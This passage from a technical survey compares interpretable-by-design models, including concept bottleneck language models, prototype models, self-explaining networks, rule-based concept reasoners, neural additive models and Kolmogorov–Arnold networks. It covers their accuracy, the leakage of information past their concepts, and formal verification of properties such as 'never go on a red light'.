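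All of these results come from Guide Labs, and no outside group appears to have published an evaluation of the model. The weights are public, so others could repeat the measurements.

### Concept labels on an opaque transformer

Training on concept labels may produce convincing labels that don't show how the model reached its answer. In the surgeon example, the transformer's layers might produce "scalpel" from a memorised phrase, and the concept layer could then output "surgery" because that label usually goes with such a hidden state. The concept loss is lower when the label is true of the text, even if the concept played no part in the earlier computation. Gao and colleagues warn that built-in explanations can be plausible without being faithful, and Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantees don't extend to every neuron or attention head.

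Whatever led the model to activate "surgery", the concept's term is part of the sum that produces the score for "scalpel", so deleting it lowers that score by exactly 1.8. A linear probe offers no such guarantee, because it may find information that the model never uses. An auditor of a concept layer can calculate every label's effect on the output and how much of the score comes from the residual.

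But this covers only the last step of the computation, and steering experiments show that it explains little of the rest. These experiments add a concept's vector to the hidden state in earlier layers. On a late pretraining checkpoint, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried. The earlier layers evidently didn't use a concept's output vector as a signal for that concept.

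Madsen and colleagues then also trained the model with added vectors during mid-training. On scales from 0 to 2, the presence of the target concept in the generated text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The combined score of 1.148 is still slightly below the 1.156 they got from the earlier checkpoint by naming and describing the concept in the prompt.

### Concepts for proteins and text

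The design is easier to test on proteins, because software can calculate many protein properties directly from the sequence. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen et al., 2024) describes a model that fills in missing amino acids using 718 concepts, such as molecular weight and how strongly the protein repels water. The concept values describe the whole protein, while a separate vector for each position carries other information. A penalty discourages overlap between the two. A single linear layer combines them, so a biologist can read from its weights which amino acids a property makes more likely.

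Ismail and colleagues changed one concept value at a time, let the model rewrite up to 5% of the sequence, and recalculated the property. The property changed about three times as much as in other models that accept desired properties as inputs. To measure how much the concepts worsened the model's predictions, they used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. At 150 million parameters, the concept model had a perplexity of 3.20 on a set of antibodies, compared with 2.97 for an ordinary model called LBSTER and 4.84 for another called ESM2. At 3 billion parameters, its perplexity of 2.50 was lower than ESM2's 3.01, but LBSTER has no result at that size, so it is hard to say how much the concepts worsen predictions in larger protein models.

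CB-LLM (2025) applies a similar design to text. According to Gao and colleagues, it has an unlabelled path next to the concepts and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from that path. One network is trained to recover the information while another is trained to hide it. This helps keep the unlabelled path from duplicating the concepts, but the path can still carry anything the concepts don't cover. The concept sets are also much narrower than Steerling's. Those for news articles are categories such as sport and business.

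### Word senses in Backpack models

Backpack language models (2023) expose word senses instead of concepts. Each word in the vocabulary has several "sense vectors" that stay the same in every context. A transformer reads the text and gives each sense a non-negative weight, and the weighted sum of the vectors goes to a linear output layer. "Bank" might have one sense that makes words about money more likely and another that makes words about rivers more likely, and a user can see how much each contributed to the prediction of the next word. Editing a sense vector changes its effect wherever the model uses that sense.

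This design has no residual, so the senses account for the whole score. However, the transformer that computes the weights is still opaque, so a user can't see why it gave the river sense more weight. Gao and colleagues point out that a sum of fixed vectors may be too limited when meanings interact in ways that aren't additive.

### Prototypes in PRISM

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a model that replaces named concepts with prototypes, which are vectors that training pulls towards clusters of similar hidden states. PRISM compares each hidden state with its prototypes, activates the most similar ones and adds up their vectors, with a residual for whatever they don't capture. The largest version has 16,384 prototypes and uses at most 32 per token. The team works at Harvard and Guide Labs, so the paper isn't independent evidence for Guide Labs'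 approach.

Each prototype favours certain tokens and has nearby training passages that a user can look up. One responds to phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". After training, a language model named this prototype "psychological concepts". PRISM therefore needs no labelled corpus, but designers can't choose its concepts in advance.

Users can also suppress prototypes without retraining. Ley and colleagues reversed the influence of 86 prototypes whose favoured tokens matched a list of sexual keywords. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no measurable loss of text quality. A language model scored both the sexual content and the text quality.

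Unlike Steerling, PRISM can be compared with ordinary models of the same size and training data. The first table row for each size shows models trained on 10 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb-Edu collection, and the last row shows models trained on a different collection, Nemotron-CC.

| Parameters | Data | Ordinary perplexity | PRISM perplexity | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
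| 124 million | FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 0.09 |
| 350 million | FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 0.13 |
| 760 million | FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 billion | Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 0.14 |

The extra loss shows no clear trend with model size. It drops at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, but that model came from a later run with twice as many prototypes and far fewer active at once, so its size may not be the reason. On Nemotron-CC, the model of the same size has the largest extra loss in the table.

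In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the parameter count and slow training by less than 3%. On benchmarks, PRISM stays within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary models. On Nemotron-CC, however, PRISM needed much more training data to match the ordinary model's perplexity. After 40 billion tokens, its perplexity was still slightly higher than the ordinary model's after 10 billion, and it fell below that level only at 50 billion.

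## Simple models whose parameters a network generates

A linear bottleneck model applies the same weights to every input, which makes it easy to read but forces it to give the same answer to any two scenes with the same concept values. Barbiero and colleagues remove this restriction with their scheme, "neural generation and interpretable execution". For each input, a network outputs both the concepts C and the parameters W of a simple model, and the simple model computes the answer from C. If the network outputs a single C and a single W, the general equation from the first section reduces to P(Y | C; W), which is one run of the simple model.

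In Barbiero's braking example, a linear model gives "ambulance" a weight of 2. The other numbers in this table are invented. The car brakes when the score is positive.

| Scene | "Ambulance" (value × weight) | "Green light" (value × weight) | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance approaching | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2 | 0.6 | brake |
| Ambulance parked at the kerb | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2 | −0.75 | drive |

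The concept values are the same in both scenes, so the different answers come entirely from the weight on "ambulance". A user can see that this weight fell from 2 to 0.5, but not why. The generated weights carry information that the concepts lack (whether the ambulance is moving), so they are a side channel.

Barbiero and colleagues compare such a model to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The owner has to think about only one knob at a time, but someone verifying the thermostat's behaviour for the whole year has to check all 365 knobs and the mechanism that controls the light.

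### Self-explaining networks

An early version of the idea comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Their model has the form

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h_i(x)

where h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present and θ_i(x) is the weight that a network generates for it. The model learns its concepts without labels. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version, keeps the concepts informative, and a sparsity penalty discourages overlap between them. People then work out what each concept means by looking at the training examples that activate it most. In a model for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes and counted strongly towards "7".

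A generated weight can mislead a reader about what the model would do if the input changed. For example, f(x) = x² can be written as θ(x) · h(x) with θ(x) = x and h(x) = x. At x = 3 the reader sees a weight of 3 and expects that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.3. The output rises by 0.61, because the weight changes too.

To discourage this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a stability penalty to the training loss:

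‖∇f(x) − Σ_i θ_i(x) · ∇h_i(x)‖

The first term is how the output changes as x changes, and the second is how it would change if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference is Σ_i h_i(x) · ∇θ_i(x), so the penalty measures the effect of the weights changing with x. For x² at x = 3, the true slope is 6, the displayed slope is 3, and the penalty is 3. A coefficient λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability during training.

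Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report accuracy on par with unrestricted networks on handwritten digits, standard benchmark datasets and a set of criminal risk scores.

### Why a linear form is not enough

Without further conditions, any function fits the self-explaining form. Use a single concept that always equals 1 and let its weight be the whole network:

h(x) = 1, θ(x) = f(x), so θ(x) · h(x) = f(x)

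For every input, the user sees a linear model with one weight, and that weight is the answer. Such a model is as accurate as the unrestricted network because it is the same network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge the problem, writing that a model with unconstrained weights is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network.

Their stability penalty does catch this particular trick, but it misses others:

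| Concepts | Weights | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) = 1 | θ(x) = f(x) | the size of f's gradient |
| h(x) = f(x) | θ(x) = 1 | 0 |
| h(x) = x, the raw inputs | θ(x) = ∇f(x), for a ReLU network f without biases | 0 almost everywhere |

In the second row, the answer is in the concept rather than the weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require concepts to be interpretable, which would exclude this, but they let the designer decide which concepts qualify as interpretable. The autoencoder doesn't exclude it either, because one concept can hold the answer while the others reconstruct the image.

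The last row works because a ReLU network without biases is made of linear pieces that all pass through zero, so f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. The XOR network at the start of this report is an example. Its weights switch between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the penalty is zero except where the two inputs are equal. These two pieces explain XOR well. But a deep network can have an enormous number of pieces, and its weights can change abruptly between two images that look alike. Training is unlikely to penalize these changes, because few training examples lie exactly on a boundary between pieces.

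A simple formula for one input therefore explains little by itself. It becomes informative if the same formula covers many inputs, or if the user knows which formulas the network can produce.

### Prototypes and generated weights

Barbiero and colleagues also include prototype networks in this family. The best-known version, from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training image. A linear layer then adds up the similarity scores. On bird photographs, this version was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same image encoders without prototypes.

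The weights in that layer stay fixed after training, so a user can inspect all of them in advance. The prototypes are harder to understand. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, argue that a prototype made of an odd pattern of pixels may mean nothing to a person. Even when the prototype is a clear patch, such as a bird's wing, the user can't tell whether the network matches its colour, texture or outline.

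A hypernetwork is a network that outputs another model's weights. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) uses one to generate a separate linear model for each row of a table, and reports accuracy comparable to that of leading classifiers. Unclear concepts are not a problem here because table columns such as age or income already have meanings, but weights that change from row to row still are. CBM-AUC, a concept model from 2022, similarly generates a weight for every concept. According to Debot and Marra, it also adds unlabelled concepts, so some of its weights apply to quantities without names.

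### Rules generated for one input

The deep concept reasoner, from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), generates a logic rule instead of weights. For each concept, a network outputs how relevant the concept is and whether the rule needs it to be present or absent. The model then evaluates the rule with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Suppose the rule is "brake if there is an ambulance and no green light", and the truth values are 0.9 for "ambulance" and 0.2 for "green light". Multiplying the truth values of the rule's two conditions gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

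Debot and Marra show how such a rule can bypass the concepts. Suppose five concepts are all true and the correct answer is "yes". The network could generate a rule that requires all five, a rule that requires only two, or a rule with no conditions, which is always true. All three give the right answer, but with the last, the network alone determines the answer and the concepts have no effect, just as when h(x) = 1.

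A user also can't know in advance which rule or weights the network will generate for a new input. Even after someone has read the rules for 10,000 images, the next image may produce a different one. A formal verifier could try to bound the generated parameters over a whole set of images, but it would then have to analyse the deep network, which the simple model was meant to avoid.

Designers can instead restrict what the network is able to generate. In the braking example, suppose the last layer keeps the weight on "ambulance" at 2 or more and the weight on "green light" at −1.5 or more. With "ambulance" at 1, the score is then at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the car brakes whatever weights the network generates. However, the car now also brakes for an ambulance parked at the kerb.

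### Selecting from a fixed rulebook

The concept memory reasoner, which Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts the network much further. The model learns a small set of rules during training, and afterwards a network called the selector can only choose among them, so a person can read every rule before using the model.

Each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and". Every concept has one of three roles in a rule: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. Four concepts therefore allow 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. For an input x, the probability of "yes" is

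p(y = 1 | x) = Σ_s p(s | x) · r_s(c)

where p(s | x) is the selector's probability for rule s, and r_s(c) is 1 if the concept values c satisfy that rule and 0 otherwise. (If the concepts are probabilities instead of yes/no values, r_s multiplies them.)

Accuracy alone often doesn't determine a concept's role. If every training scene that uses a certain rule for "go" has no red light, "red light must be absent" and "red light is irrelevant" fit the data equally well. Debot and colleagues add a training term that favours rules resembling the examples they apply to. A role that matches the concept's label scores 1, "irrelevant" scores 0.5, and a contradictory role scores 0. Here the term favours "must be absent", which is also the safer rule.

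### Checking "never go on a red light"

Suppose a driving model has four yes/no concepts and three rules for the answer "go".

| Rule | Red light | Green light | Pedestrian | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crossing with a green light | absent | present | absent | absent |
| 2. Crossing without traffic lights | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| 3. Moving off to let an ambulance past | absent | irrelevant | absent | present |

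There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of concept values, and 8 include a red light. Checking the three rules on these 8 takes 24 evaluations, and all return false. So the model can't output "go" when its concepts include a red light, whichever rule the selector picks. This proves the property for every input, provided that "red light" means the encoder's value for that concept.

If training had instead made the red light irrelevant in rule 3, the rule would be true for a red light with an ambulance and no pedestrian, whether or not the green light was also on. Two of the 24 evaluations would be true, and an engineer would know which rule to fix. The check doesn't include the selector, so it would flag rule 3 even if the selector never chose that rule at a red light.

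Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 37 concepts and five rules would require about 340 billion evaluations. Debot and colleagues used simple enumeration in their tests and suggest standard verification software for larger cases. To verify a prohibition like this one, though, it is enough to check whether each rule requires the red light to be absent. That takes three look-ups here and five in the larger model. This is another case where knowing a function's form matters more than the size of its table.

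The check doesn't test whether the encoder recognises red lights. If glare hides a red light and the encoder detects no lights, rule 2 is satisfied and the car may go. The proof still holds, because it covers only the concept values. An encoder that misses 1% of red lights can therefore send a car through some of them even though the rulebook passed the check.

Some desirable properties are also much harder to satisfy. Suppose the positive answer is "brake" and the model must always brake for an ambulance. The selector may pick any rule, so every rule for "brake" must be true whenever an ambulance is present. This allows only rules whose sole condition is an ambulance and rules with no conditions. The designer can avoid the problem by making "go" the positive answer and requiring that the model never go when an ambulance is present. Rule 3 would then violate this requirement, so the designer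 would have to decide whether cars should make way for ambulances this way.

One of the checks by Debot and colleagues relies on an assumption about the encoder. Their model for photographs of faces had 12 concepts and three rules for "wavy hair", and they verified that it never gives this answer for a bald person. Two of the rules require "bald" to be absent. The third requires all 12 concepts to be present, including "bald", "blond hair" and "bangs". They treat this rule as always false because nobody is both bald and blond. But the encoder estimates each concept separately, and nothing in the model prevents it from reporting both. Across all combinations of concept values, one of the 6,144 evaluations breaks the property.

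### What the selector can still decide

Debot and colleagues prove that their model is a universal classifier, meaning that it can match any neural network that gives yes/no answers, whatever its concepts are. The proof needs only three rules:

- "yes" without conditions
- "yes" if every concept is present
- "yes" if every concept is absent

To answer "yes", the selector picks the unconditional rule. To answer "no", it picks a false rule from the other two, since at least one of them is always false. The concepts then no longer affect the answer, and Debot and colleagues concede that the selector "simply becomes a proxy" for the answer.

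An unconditional rule for "go" fails the red-light check on all eight combinations. A universal classifier can't pass this check, because it must be able to answer "go" for some image with a red light. The theorem about accuracy and the guarantee about red lights therefore can't both apply to the same trained model.

Unconditional rules also appear in trained models. One model classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative using 12 concepts, and its rulebook has an unconditional rule for each answer. It also has rules that can never be true in practice, because they require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. By choosing between the unconditional and impossible rules, the selector can give either answer to any review. The more sensible rules also conflict. A review that calls the food and the service bad, and doesn't mention ambience or noise, satisfies one of the rules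 for "negative" and one of the rules for "positive", so someone who knows the whole rulebook and all the concept values still can't predict the model's answer.

Debot and Marra measured low Sidechannel Independence Scores, which reflect this dependence on the selector, even for adding two handwritten digits, where suitable rules exist. The way the model learns its rules seems to be part of the cause. When they supplied rules from a decision tree and let the model learn three more, it was nearly perfectly accurate on this task and hardly depended on the selector.

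### Accuracy, rules and training

Debot and colleagues compared both rule-based designs with a deep network that has no concepts. Except on the bird data, a test example counts as correct only if the model gets every answer about it right. For a face, those answers are sex, black hair and wavy hair. The bird figures are AUCs for ten species, and guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Deep network | Deep concept reasoner | Concept memory reasoner | Most rules per answer | Hours for one run |
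|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 83.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 20 | 4.1 |
| Adding digits, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 20 | 4.1 |
| Odd or even coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 6 | 4.4 |
| Faces | 65.3% | 35.7% | 63.2% | 5 | 3.7 |
| Birds (AUC) | 64.1% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88.7% | 67.3% | 85.1% | 15 | 0.1 |

The memory reasoner scores two to four points below the deep network on faces, birds and reviews. It scores much higher on adding digits, but this is weak evidence for the design because the deep network learned only from the sums, while the concept models also had a label for each digit. The deep network's results on that task also varied widely between runs.

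The deep concept reasoner does much worse on faces and reviews, and no better than guessing on birds. The memory reasoner's developers produced all these figures, though several of them had also worked on the earlier model. To prevent leakage, they rounded every model's concepts to yes or no, which may have hurt some designs more than others.

Each training run takes a few hours at most on a consumer graphics card. Labelling is a larger burden, since training on about 200,000 faces with 37 concepts requires roughly 7.4 million concept labels. The selector can also settle on a poor choice of rules during training, so Debot and colleagues reset it every 10 to 40 passes through the data. They chose some settings, including the size of the rulebook, partly by looking at the resulting rules. This is reasonable for a developer who wants readable rules, but it makes the published rulebooks look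 better than a first attempt would.

A short rulebook may still be hard to read if its rules are long. For adding digits, the model learned exactly the right rules, one for each of the 100 pairs of digits. For birds, it has at most three rules per species, but the rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 of the 112 concepts to be present and the other 93 to be absent, so a single wrong value makes the rule false.

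People can also edit the rules during training. In one experiment, Debot and colleagues made the rulebook for adding digits too small, so the model merged "1 and 2" with "3 and 0" into a single vague rule for a sum of 3. After they added the rule "1 and 2", the model used it for images of those digits, and its own rule became "3 and 0". An engineer could similarly edit every rule for "go" to require that there be no red light. The property would then hold by construction, and nobody would need to check it after retraining.

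### Rules for the concepts themselves

A year later, *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extended the rulebook to the concepts, so that rules can predict one concept from another. Its hierarchical model might use the rule "danger in front if a pedestrian is present" and then the rule "brake if there is danger in front". If a user corrects "pedestrian", the model recalculates "danger in front" and then the decision to brake.

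The model learns a priority number for each concept, and a concept's rules may refer only to concepts with higher numbers, which prevents circular definitions. It rounds every concept to yes or no before passing it on, which limits leakage between the levels. The resulting graph shows the order in which the model computes its concepts, and Debot and colleagues stress that they don't claim it describes causes in the world.

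They report accuracy comparable to that of the best concept models. The computation needed for the training objective grows with the square of the number of concepts, rather than in proportion to it as in the 2024 model. With 112 concepts and the same number of rules, the objective takes about 112 times as much computation.

The hierarchical model is a universal classifier even with only two rules per concept. For example, exactly one of the rules "danger if a pedestrian is present" and "danger if no pedestrian is present" is true in any scene, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them. A rule may therefore show "danger in front" following from "pedestrian" when the value was actually determined by the selector, which also receives unlabelled information from the image.

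The concepts at the top of the graph have no rules, and an ordinary neural network still predicts them directly from the image. "Red light" would probably be one of these, because a car has to detect a red light from the image and can't deduce it from pedestrians or ambulances. The extra rules would therefore make it no easier to prove that the car will detect a red light.

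## Sums of one-variable functions

Nobody can read in advance a model that generates new weights for every input. A neural additive model avoids this problem by applying the same functions to all inputs. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input feature its own small network and added up the results:

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fK(xK)

Here β is a constant, and each fi has one input and one output. For a yes/no answer, the logistic function turns the sum into a probability. A user can plot each fi in full because it depends on a single number, and the K plots together show the whole model.

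Suppose a hospital model predicts the risk of death from age and systolic blood pressure, with β = −2. These are three points from each of its curves:

| Age | f1 | Blood pressure | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.0 | 90 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 120 | −0.6 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 180 | 0.4 |

An 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 scores −2 + 1.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, which corresponds to a risk of 25%. If the pressure is 90 instead, the score is 1.8 higher and the risk is 67%. The same drop in pressure also adds 1.8 to a 40-year-old's score, but raises the risk only from 3% to 14%. Each curve therefore shows a feature's exact contribution to the score, but the effect on the probability also depends on the other feature.

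To check that the predicted risk never falls with age, a user only has to see whether f1 ever goes down. Checking ten curves at 100 points each means reading 1,000 values, whereas a table of every combination of those input values would have 10^20 rows. A later section covers constraints that force a curve to rise.

The plots depend on a convention, because adding 5 to f1 and subtracting 5 from f2 moves both curves without changing their sum. Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data.

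### Pairs of features

No additive model can compute XOR, however complicated its curves are, for the same reason that no linear model can. Its outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), because both sums equal f1(0) + f1(1) + f2(0) + f2(1). For XOR, the sums would have to be 0 and 2. Thresholding the output at zero doesn't help, because the first sum would have to be negative and the second non-negative.

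A term that depends on both features repairs this. With f1 = x1, f2 = x2 and f12 = −2·x1·x2, the sum is XOR on binary inputs. A user can plot f12 as a heat map, but the number of possible plots grows quickly:

| Features | Curves | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

Agarwal and colleagues left pairs out of their models, but they describe an earlier method for tree-based additive models that includes at most ten pairs. It fits the single-feature curves first and then picks the pairs that best explain the remaining error. The order matters because f12 could also represent all of XOR by itself, with f1 and f2 flat at zero. The model's outputs would be the same, but someone reading its curves would think that neither feature has any effect of its own.

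### Accuracy of additive models

The table shows some of the original results from Agarwal and colleagues. The first two columns are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the last two are root-mean-square errors.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care | Card fraud | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
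| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

The additive model matches the deep network on the first two tasks, but its error is 5% higher on credit scores and 14% higher on house prices. Missing interactions between variables may explain the gap on house prices. The curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, and an additive model has to add the same amount to the predicted price of every house at that longitude, however far it is from the city.

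More recent models include interactions between features, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports that they are much more accurate than purely additive ones. Models with a sparse selection of pairs were at least as accurate as models with all pairs on seven of nine datasets, and at most about one point worse on the other two, so a person may need to read only a fraction of the possible heat maps. On bike-rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% as the limit rose from two features per term to four, though the researchers also allowed larger groups of linked features with each increase.

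### Proofs about one curve at a time

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use formal verification to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a model's answer. If these features keep their values, the answer stays the same even when all the others change by up to a chosen amount. In an ordinary network, the number of verifier runs needed to find this set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

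In an additive model, the verifier can bound the worst effect of each feature separately. Suppose a model approves any loan application that scores 0 or more, and one application scores 1.0. Changes in income can lower its score by at most 0.9, changes in debt by at most 0.5, and changes in account age by at most 0.3. If debt and account age both vary, the score falls by at most 0.8, so fixing income alone guarantees approval. The usual method frees one feature at a time in an order chosen beforehand. If it frees income first, a margin of only 0.1 remains, so it must fix both debt and account age.

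On breast cancer data, Bassan and colleagues' explanations averaged 4 features, compared with about 16 for the usual method, and took 36 seconds to compute instead of about 635. On credit data from the company FICO, they were also shorter (5.6 features against 9.5 or more) but took longer.

They also tested the common practice of reading the curves from sampled points. When they replaced each verifier run with 1,000 evenly spaced points, α,β-CROWN could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on one dataset and 25% on another. A plot can miss a narrow spike between two sampled points. Such spikes are a realistic concern because Agarwal and colleagues designed a hidden unit to help their curves jump sharply.

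Interactions make such proofs harder because a feature can appear in several terms. In an example from *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, two terms contribute −2 and 3 when a shared feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, but adding each term's worst case gives −4. The paper proves that, once terms may contain some fixed number of features, finding the smallest explanation is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network.

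A designer can accept the pessimistic total of −4, which is safe but may produce longer explanations, or merge terms that share features and bound each merged group as a whole. Merging works well if the groups stay small, but the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 already form a group of four features. With sparse pairs and merged groups, the explanations were shorter than the usual method's on all nine datasets. On the FICO data they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% or more.

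### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A designer can stack several layers of one-variable functions instead of adding pairwise terms. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which every connection has its own learned curve and each unit only adds up the values it receives. The curves are mainly splines, which are smooth chains of short polynomial pieces. In an ordinary fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection has only a weight.

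A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model. With two layers, it can compute XOR on binary inputs using three curves:

h = x1 + (−x2), then y = h²

The curves are a rising line for x1, a falling line for x2 and a parabola for h. They are easy to plot but harder to interpret than an additive model's. Although the line for x1 always rises, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the answer when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is 1. A reader has to follow h into the next layer to work out what h means. Even a small KAN with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 8 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 = 400 curves.

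Liu and colleagues simplify their networks before interpreting them. Their main evidence that people can read KANs comes from small problems in knot theory and physics.

### What the representation theorem guarantees

KANs take their name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1956–57. Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations*, traces it to the 13th of David Hilbert's famous list of mathematical problems. The theorem says that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain, such as inputs between 0 and 1, has the exact form

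f(x1, …, xn) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, p runs from 1 to n, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. For two inputs, this takes ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ.

The theorem guarantees that these functions exist, but not that they are smooth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can be "non-smooth and even fractal", so training may be unable to find them. In Kolmogorov's version, the inner functions are the same for every f with n inputs, so a reader could learn nothing about a particular f from their plots. Everything specific to f would be in the outer functions.

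The theorem describes a network with two layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first two-layer prototypes performed poorly, and his colleague Max Tegmark suggested adding layers. Extra layers can allow smoother curves. For example, three layers of smooth curves can compute exp(sin(x1² + x2²) + sin(x3² + x4²)), but two may not be enough. Liu and colleagues know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks.

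They prove instead that if a function has a sufficiently smooth representation in some number of layers, cubic splines with G intervals can approximate it with an error of at most C/G⁴. Doubling G cuts this bound by a factor of 16. The constant C depends on the function, and the result doesn't guarantee that a smooth representation exists or that training will find it.

### KANs compared with ordinary networks

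Liu and colleagues claimed in an early abstract that "much smaller" KANs could match or beat "much larger" MLPs. In a later revision, they limited the claim of better accuracy and interpretability to small-scale science tasks, and in the version they published in 2025, they concede that training is slow.

KANs and MLPs are hard to compare fairly because a KAN does much more arithmetic per parameter. *KAN or MLP* (2024) derives formulas for matching them by parameter count or by number of operations. In a small example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 arithmetic operations per input, about 16 times as many as the 36 needed by an MLP with 25 parameters. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) compares networks with about 815,000 parameters each. The KAN needs 52.9 million operations, about 32 times as many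 as the MLP's 1.63 million.

A KAN can still train faster than an MLP if it is small enough. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best KAN had far fewer parameters than the best MLP and trained significantly faster, but the MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate. The researchers then shrank the MLP to about the KAN's parameter count. The best of these smaller MLPs kept all 11 hidden layers, so matching parameter counts alone doesn't determine which MLP is a fair comparison.

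In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) found that KANs were more accurate than MLPs on 9 of 12 tabular datasets, with an average advantage of 1.8 percentage points across all 12. But they did not match the networks' parameters or compute. On three datasets, the KAN had four to five times as many parameters as the MLP, and the MLP was more accurate on two of them. On the other nine, both networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, which gave the KAN about 16 times as many parameters.

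| Dataset | MLP accuracy | KAN accuracy | MLP training | KAN training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 62.1% | 66.9% | 0.9 s | 48 s |
| Mushrooms | 81.8% | 85.1% | 2.0 s | 629 s |
| Student dropout | 71.3% | 71.5% | 0.6 s | 83 s |
| Enron emails | 9.1% | 6.4% | 3.1 s | 7,101 s |

Toledo and colleagues also did not tune either design, so a larger or better-tuned MLP might close the gap at a fraction of the training time. Their results are weak evidence that putting curves on the connections improves accuracy by itself.

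### Bounding the output of a KAN

Many verifiers rely on activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU, but a KAN's splines are curved. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) replace each curve with straight pieces and bound the error.

In the XOR example, h lies between −1 and 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The two-piece function |h| − 1/8 ranges from −1/8 to 7/8 and is never more than 1/8 away from h², so y must lie between −1/4 and 1. With four equal pieces, the largest error is 1/32 and the lower bound improves to −1/16, closer to the true minimum of 0.

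Using more pieces tightens the bounds but makes verification harder. Schwartz and colleagues therefore fix the total number of pieces and assign them to the curves where they most reduce the error bound for the whole network. On KANs with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this consistently gave tighter output bounds than using the same number of pieces for every curve, and took roughly the same total time.

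Schwartz and colleagues describe the verification of KANs as relatively unexplored. Earlier work includes a KAN whose curves can only rise, so evaluating it at two corners of the input region gives its exact output range. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) studies certified robustness in KAN image classifiers. Being able to plot a KAN's curves doesn't make it robust. Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which standard KANs were about as vulnerable as MLPs to small, deliberately chosen input changes.

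### Correlated features

Suppose two features always have equal values in the training data, such as the same measurement from two instruments. These additive models then make identical predictions on all of that data:

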